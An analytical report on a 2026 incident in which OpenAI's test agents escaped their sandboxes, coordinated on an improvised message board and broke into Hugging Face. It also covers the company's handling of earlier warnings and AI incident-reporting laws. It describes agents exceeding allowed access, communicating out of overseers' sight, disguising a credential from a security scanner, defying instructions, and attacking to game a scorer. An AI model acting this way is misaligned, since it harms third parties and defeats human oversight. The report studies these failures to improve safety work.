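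If a model behaves well whenever it expects somebody to be watching, even a long record of good conduct in tests and monitored use is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects no check. This seriously weakens the developers' argument, because that record is their main evidence. Extending the record would add little, so they would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, or ways to examine what is happening inside it.

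## Did OpenAI act on the warnings before the Hugging Face breach?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks measuring how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had set up the tests to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. Its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August, also describes what its staff had seen in the weeks before.

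According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used in a more restricted form. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five data sets that seemed to be connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

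### Two months of warnings

The precursors began with tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it was not allowed to reach. It tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. The agent failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Agents that were supposed to work alone found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

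Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report does not record what the team did in response.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to the summary in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But according to OpenAI's own report, that decision came a month after the sighting, so its staff had two chances to act.

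The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July they sent it so much traffic that it stopped working, and on 5 July responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt it, stopped giving new agents a shared credential and blocked the route the agents had used to take control. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software.

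The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board using a different method. Over the next three days they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, shared them on the board and used them to start the break-in. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

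Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. A large group of agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the outside reviewers could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. When Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. On 19 July a new alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to stop ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials from its own investigation.

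### Ignored, fixed or learned from?

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has recorded | Ignored, on the published account |
| 27 June | Agents using the package server for messages and to get into the network | Investigated, then let the evaluation run | Ignored |
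| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of the server | Rebuilt it, closed the route and told JFrog | Local fix |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server with almost no record | Resumed the evaluations | Relied on the local fix |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, then the link to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and, within days, the model | Containment, followed by some learning |

In late May the team that saw the activity could have known that the barriers between agents and around them had failed. It could not have known that hundreds of agents would later cooperate to attack another company. The logs contained a better clue. On 26 May agents had used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed on the internet, to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and it does not say that anyone noticed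 it at the time. It was still a precursor, since the July attack also began with exposed Hugging Face credentials.

The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders already understood most of what was happening. OpenAI's report does not give the staff's reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so staff may have excused the attack because signs of hacking look normal during the test. That would be the opposite of the mistake behind the November 1979 alarm, when staff took a test for an attack.

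Once responders knew that agents were getting around the sealed environment, they had a reason to stop the test, even if they could not predict a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed the model's usual restrictions for this test and relied on that environment to keep it safe. Stopping would have caused some delay to an internal measurement. A defender could fairly answer that hindsight singles out this alert from many others. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts came to nothing, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong a sign this one was.

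By 5 July the staff had much more evidence, and their repair was competent but incomplete. They removed the shared credential, which protected against more than the one flaw, and JFrog could protect its other customers. But according to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The people deciding whether it was safe to restart therefore did not have this information.

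How OpenAI classified the event probably mattered too. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood even the breach itself mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models pursuing hard tasks by unacceptable means. A security team finds and closes the hole, but this leaves the agents' tendency to look for holes, which OpenAI's training had strengthened. Investigators later found that the research model had earned rewards in training for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that it did so more often as training went on. OpenAI had also trained it during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open.

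So on 7 July OpenAI went back to running the same kind of agent, with the rebuilt server as the new barrier. The company, or at least its responders, knew that agents would try to get out, but it had almost no evidence about how well the server would hold. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it had failed on 6 July. Those failures could have reassured anyone who saw them, but they also showed that something was still trying.

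The precursors shared another cause that staff could have tackled, which was that agents looked for a way out when they had an impossible task. This happened with the spreadsheet on 8 May, the missing file on 12 May, and ExploitGym. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. Removing the impossible ones would have been hard, because it is often unclear whether a flaw can be exploited, but OpenAI could have set aside every task that no model had solved, at least until it had a barrier it trusted.

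The agents were willing to go to great lengths for a small gain. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

### The post of 20 July

On the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it also published a much more positive account of learning from a model's failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures. While a limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring, the model began doing things that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

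In one case, staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack channel. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it, and stated this purpose in its written reasoning.

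OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. They also built a monitor that examines a whole series of actions instead of one at a time and can pause the session. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The company concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

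There is a good case for that conclusion. The staff noticed a problem while few people were using the model, had the authority to stop, and did. Their tests and monitor address a class of behaviour, so they should still be useful when the next model finds a different weakness. They also checked the repair before relying on it. The staff who restarted ExploitGym seem to have done little of this checking. This episode is a better example of what the developers say deployment can teach them than the correction of GPT-4o, because the fault was rarer and harder to see.

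The timing supports the other reading. If OpenAI had restored access several weeks before 20 July, then by about the end of June it had already paused one model for escaping its sandbox and built a monitor to catch such behaviour. In those same weeks, the on-call staff let ExploitGym run. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. The breach happened outside the work where OpenAI had applied the lesson.

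Neither document says whether the long-running model drove the attack on Hugging Face. Both describe an unreleased research model with unusual persistence, but OpenAI may well have had several. Either way, OpenAI applied what it had learned to only one use of one model. If it was the same model, OpenAI restored it to some staff and reported no serious trouble while agents running on it were attacking another company during a test. If it was a different one, two models had shown the same tendency, and what staff learned from the first did not prevent the second from attacking Hugging Face.

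The evidence for the repair is also weak. OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations, and it acknowledges that a model will not always attempt the same action on a second run, so part of the improvement could be chance. The company also graded the severity of the missed actions itself. It gave a low severity rating to a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that part of the system. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran. No safeguard intervened, so the outcome was luck by the definition used for the nuclear cases. The damage would probably have been limited, but grading an event by how it ended is the mistake participants made in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

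### Would other safeguards have caught the agents?

OpenAI makes two claims about what would have happened with better protection. The first is that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe, and it offers three pieces of evidence for this.

The filters that block dangerous hacking requests would very likely have flagged the agents' answers to high-risk ExploitGym tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who did not test this, also think the filters would have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would have prevented the breach by stopping the agents from doing the test OpenAI had assigned. This does not show that the filters can distinguish an assigned hack from an unauthorized one.

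After the breach, OpenAI also found in an experiment that the instructions and software surrounding its models in products can reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. The figure is preliminary, and the reduction may not occur in every case. Even if it did, the danger would not fall a hundredfold. The main message board started with a single agent, and hundreds of others then used what it and its successors had found. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would have left 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board. They would have achieved much less than 1,200, but a small number of agents made the discoveries that mattered most in the attack.

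The last is a product feature in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That is encouraging, because stopping an early action would have stopped the later ones that depended on it. But there is some reason to doubt AI reviewers. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records and found that it often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically. In one case an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

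The people running the test had none of these safeguards, because the test required the filters to be off. The claim is therefore more a reassurance to OpenAI's customers than an answer to how to test dangerous abilities safely.

OpenAI's second claim is that the monitor it has since installed, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The timing makes this possible, since agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems about 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. The agents also wrote very openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, which is the easiest kind of behavior for such a monitor to catch.

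The claim still rests on a test of a case whose answer was known. OpenAI used hindsight from its retrospective reviews to improve its detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. If the installed monitor also benefited from that hindsight, its success on that breach is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. The company also gives no false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false pages, and staff may start to assume that the next page is false too.

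An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June staff got an alert, investigated it correctly and let the test run. On 5 July they got another and restarted testing within two days. OpenAI needed a rule for responding to warnings at least as much as it needed more warnings.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, although on 29 July it found one more version of the same family and had to shut that down too. Its August report then set out wider changes:

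- It has removed or narrowed internet access from its research systems, and it blocks indirect routes for high-risk work.
- High-risk model code has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, on the assumption that any one part may fail.
- AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of its frontier models during training and testing, and the company aims to extend them to every use in which a model has tools.
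- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Training runs will have set thresholds for when misbehaviour requires action, and staff will test the alignment of models that the company never plans to release.
- A new protocol will define which events staff must escalate, including attempted escapes and unauthorized contact between agents, and who decides on pausing and restarting.

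The 30-minute rule is the most important of these for learning from near-misses, because an evaluation is now supposed to stop unless somebody shows that the alert was false, whereas in June it continued unless somebody showed that it had to stop. The American nuclear industry does something similar when a reactor's licence sets a deadline for repairing a safety system. The 30-minute rule also requires staff to ask whether the alert was real, so it matters less whether any harm followed.

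Staff are "expected" to pause, but OpenAI has not said what happens if they don't. In August it was still building the system that would end an evaluation when nobody answered a page. Several other measures were also still plans, including the escalation protocol and the tool for stopping every test of a given kind at once. The rule about alerts also would not help with an observation like the one in late May, which reached a team and perhaps went no further, unless the new protocol requires that team to report it.

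These changes are still much closer to organizational learning than the 5 July repair. They do not depend on which flaw the agents find, and they cover models that never reach a customer. These agents did their damage before any release, in a test meant to make release safer, which shows a limit in the argument for iterative deployment.

### What the outside reviewers were not asked

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and read, or had AI read, the records of about 1,300 agents. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

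Their agreement of 29 July contained seven questions. These asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they cooperated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. Wijk and colleagues list what was left out:

- the earlier incidents in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went;
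- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The period included the alert of 27 June and the repair of 5 and 6 July, but none of the questions covered staff decisions, and almost all the records the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' text. The reviewers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say that, while drafting, they were conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

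The review is good evidence about what the agents did, but it gives no evidence about whether OpenAI's staff handled the warnings well. The only source on that is the company's own report, in which OpenAI says that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents and that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decisions made at NASA and the nuclear commands became clear only when outsiders could question the people who had made them.

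### Did one company's events warn another?

Other developers' agents also broke out of their instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards had appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. When California sued OpenAI in November, the company's spokesman Drew Pusateri called misbehaving models a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had their own warnings. But he did not say when each company identified the problem, so his statement does not show whether those warnings came early enough to help OpenAI.

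OpenAI mentions no lesson from another developer in its account of May to July. Its staff relied on their own alerts and logs, and Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public. Pusateri's defence can also be used against OpenAI, because if the whole industry knew that models behaved this way, OpenAI had more reason to take its own precursors seriously.

OpenAI did share information about the flawed software. It told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the takeover, and the two companies later checked the repairs together. Software companies have long reported flaws to one another, and the recipient knows how to respond. OpenAI describes no similar step for its staff's other finding, that agents in separate sandboxes had begun to cooperate. Another developer running a similar test on 7 July could not have learned from that finding.

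OpenAI quickly withdrew the work that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but others had already seen it and built on it. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark, found the posting, used the idea and credited it. The results of the misbehaviour had reached other companies before OpenAI publicly explained in its post how the work had got out.

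The Hugging Face breach had more effect than any of the warning signs before it. It contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about where AI was heading, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Both were responses to an accident, after the harm had been done.

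### The September pause and after

The new rules had their first known serious test on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published them, when a research model exploited a configuration error during a training run and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. This was a clear change from June, when its staff did not stop a single evaluation after a more extensive escape.

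How quickly OpenAI responded is disputed. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in a complaint not yet tested in court that OpenAI detected the September behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, either nobody on call got the alert promptly or the staff did not keep to the 30 minutes. It would also mean that the automatic stop OpenAI was still building for evaluations in August did not yet protect this training run.

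OpenAI used the pause to look for weaknesses. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated when they should have been isolated. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and that OpenAI told Brotli's maintainers.

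The exercise is a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI restarted its tests a day after rebuilding the server and let the agents discover what was wrong with it. It also shows that the changes announced in August were not yet enough to prevent this kind of event. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had not found a way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out ways that take more effort, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked at it for days.

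METR and Redwood said on 22 October that, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's claim that its new monitor would have given a day's warning depends on agents not finding such a weakness first.

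By then OpenAI had also dismissed three of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext, and that the company was punishing them for speaking up or for working with outside researchers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details. He also said he had been warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

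OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence. But protection for people who report problems works only if they believe in it, as the FAA found when its first programme received no reports. The three wrote that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

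On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The state is seeking a court order for better monitoring and secure test environments, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

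OpenAI's own report suggests that by 7 July its staff could have foreseen another escape, since agents had escaped before and the rebuilt server was nearly untested. An organized attack on a particular company was much harder to foresee, and the only sign pointing to Hugging Face was in logs that nobody is known to have read at the time. There is still no public account of what the team that saw the first escapes in late May did about them, or whom it told.

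## Do the reporting rules for AI incidents capture near-misses?

When OpenAI's staff saw agents escaping in late May, the company already had to report some AI incidents to the authorities in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four sets of rules cover AI incidents that kill people. Each set's definition of a reportable incident determines whether it also covers an escape that hurts nobody.

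To compare the reporting rules, suppose that an agent escapes its sealed test environment and reaches the internet. It does no harm there, and the developer's staff find out the next day.

### California's deception clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it covers models they never release. Such a company must report any "critical safety incident". Three kinds of event qualify only if they cause harm:

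- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or injury results.
- The company loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

The remaining kind of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against the company to subvert its controls or monitoring. The company has to report this only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

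The agent in the test case probably falls outside this clause. If it got out through a badly configured server and made no attempt to hide, it deceived nobody. Even if it did disguise its actions, the clause would apply only if the company concluded that the escape showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on that scale. The company makes that judgement first, and it has reasons to prefer finding no such increase.

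The clause may not cover the July breach. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and the known losses at Hugging Face look far smaller than $1 billion, so the breach was reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a flaw in a server is not necessarily deception, and the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. The clause better fits the long-running model that disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, although that model did much less damage.

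The word "increased" is also a problem, because a company that has seen ten escapes could argue that the eleventh adds nothing to the risk it already knew about. NASA's reviewers reasoned similarly about the O-rings.

A company has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. If the 27 June alert had been reportable, OpenAI's deadline would have been 12 July, the day after its agents first took data from Hugging Face.

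The office may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but nobody has to warn other developers. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of the events of May to July. Even the versions legislators see may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires the office to send the Legislature and governor a yearly summary without company names, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027.

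Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A conscientious company could describe harmless escapes in these summaries, but a company that never assessed an escape would have nothing to summarize. A summary could also come too late, since only nine weeks passed between the first attempted escape on 8 May and the attack on Hugging Face.

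### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, which would make the gap in coverage of harmless escapes national too.

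Both states give companies less time to report. In New York, a developer has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the duty arises only once an incident has definitely happened. Under the 72-hour rule, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the first theft of data. That would have been early enough to help if the official who read it understood it and could persuade OpenAI to stop.

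In their yearly reports, which start in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois, officials may recommend changes to the law, such as a wider definition of an incident. California's Department of Technology must review some terms in SB 53 each year, such as "frontier model", but "critical safety incident" is not among them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

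- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A harmless escape leads to none of them. One of the act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it) includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects among the risks of these models. But a recital can't create a duty to report something that might have happened. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duty for general-purpose models.

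The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, is more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, so a bad enough escape might qualify. However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. Most of the agents in the July breach ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the reporting duty might not have applied.

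The code comes closest to covering near-misses in its rules on keeping records. According to its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need to document relevant information beforehand. A company that did this well would have a record of the harmless escape but would not have to send it to anyone.

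| Rules | Must a developer report a harmless escape? | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who else may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Other government bodies |
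| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not, unless it is a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Authorities bound by confidentiality |

### What a useful report would contain

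Lawmakers could close the gap by copying the nuclear regulator's precursor programme, which selects events according to which safeguards they disabled. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent gets past a barrier that its developer relied on to contain it. Staff can check that within hours, but they would struggle to judge whether an escape had "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

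The reports would also need to include more information. The three state laws require the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms also record whether the company was using the model internally. A company could truthfully describe the 27 June alert in one sentence without mentioning the message board. The EU code also requires the chain of events, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis.

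*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests dividing the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools available; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly. The July breach involved all three: training that rewarded probing, impossible tasks alongside an exploitable server, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. Each cause suggests a different repair, and rebuilding the server addressed only part of the contextual cause.

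To help investigators establish those causes, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what an agent did, documents describing the system and details of its tools, and to hand these over on request. The outside reviewers of the July breach also relied on the agent's written reasoning. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such reasoning because contributions are voluntary and the reasoning may be sensitive.

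Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They count near-misses as incidents and recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because each may know something the others don't. For example, one study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added information to another 7 percent. In the July breach, Hugging Face noticed an attack that OpenAI had missed. All three state laws let members of the public report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could at least tell the authorities.

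### Who should investigate?

METR wants outsiders to investigate the worst incidents, or at least to review the company's own investigation in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed this shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies would log all such incidents and choose the most serious for deeper study. Investigators would ask how the misbehaviour arose in training, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The reviewers of the July breach had no mandate to examine any of these questions.

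To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The developer may replace the model in that time, so it would have to keep the old one for investigators. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

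METR's proposal relies on companies to cooperate. A permanent public body could instead have legal powers, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for transport accidents. The NTSB is separate from the FAA and can't fine anyone or write regulations. It determines probable causes and makes recommendations, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It also investigates some near-collisions in which nobody was hurt. An AI board with the same powers could have asked the staff on duty on 27 June why they let the test continue. But it would need investigators whose skills AI companies pay a great deal for.

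Outside evaluators working inside a company could see warnings before anyone decides whether they are serious. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to this when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside OpenAI in May might have connected the message board with the forbidden internet access. Any effect would have depended on whether they could see the alerts, take their concerns to someone with authority over the test, and publish without the company's approval.

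Auditors have a narrower job. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord under which companies would have an external auditor. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the company nor its auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the procedures companies publish for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the act, so the audit covers it only indirectly. If a company's framework let on-call staff decide whether an alert mattered, an auditor could find that they had fully complied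 with it on 27 June.

### Objections to reporting

A company's lawyers may well advise it to write down as little as possible, since its records can be used against it in court. California's lawsuit, for example, uses OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents.

Signatories to the EU code recognize that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, although a similar approach exists for reports of data breaches. In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports and is the only official who can sue for penalties. Pilots objected to the FAA having the same two roles. Wei and Heim found that systems aiming at both learning and accountability are rare, because fines deter the people whose reports are needed. They suggest separate systems, such as a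 voluntary one for learning and another that lets citizens' complaints lead to audits.

Voluntary reporting alone would miss companies that prefer to keep quiet, but the penalty for failing to report is also weak. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. It might be better if the state required companies to report every escape but didn't penalize the escape itself when it harmed nobody and the company reported it on time. The state would still punish concealment, as the FAA can still punish a pilot who files no report.

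Employees also need protection. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, a Californian company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and does not mention outside researchers. Korbak, who says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, might not be able to rely on it.

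Publishing details can also help attackers. Until the manufacturer fixed the server, criminals could use an exact description of how agents got through it. Other agents might use it too, since Anthropic's model found and used what OpenAI's had posted on GitHub. The usual solution is to tell the manufacturer first and publish later, as OpenAI did with JFrog. Sharing only the general finding that agents in separate sandboxes had begun to cooperate would have given attackers little help.

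Companies may share less if outsiders will judge them. The reviewers of the July breach had this in mind while drafting, so the concern can already affect what outsiders write. Legal powers would let reviewers investigate without an invitation, but staff might then speak more carefully. Illinois's auditors will face a version of INPO's trade-off between candour and openness, since a developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

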